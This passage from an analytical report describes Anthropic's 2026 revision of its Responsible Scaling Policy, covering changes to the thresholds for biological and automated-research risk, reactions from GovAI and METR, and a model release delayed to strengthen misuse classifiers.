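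Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This limits the value of information in practice, because a test is less useful if its result arrives after the developer has moved on to another model.

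Anthropic also found that its caution did little to persuade others. A company can justify protecting its own model by saying it can't rule out a danger, but this gives governments and competitors little reason to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its systems are safe, which keeps the burden of proof on developers. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone, because if a careful developer paused by itself, the companies with the weakest protections might set the pace. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to require such an argument and to delay development where necessary.

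The effect on unproven claims is mixed. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against biological weapons. But the threshold for automated AI research now counts as met only if Anthropic determines that its models have reached it. Under version 2.2, failing to rule it out was enough. This change gives the company more discretion, although its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a published risk report every three to six months. That requirement is close to a signed acceptance with an end date, if each report re-examines the doubts in the last one.

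In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It was also concerned that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable, though whether the second proves correct depends on what those companies do.

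Under its new policy, Anthropic can still act before it has proof. The threshold for automated research covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company observes or expects. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

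At the end of November, Anthropic combined several of the four responses. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed a model's public release. The delay was partly a response to a known gap, because Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also limited employees' use of the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
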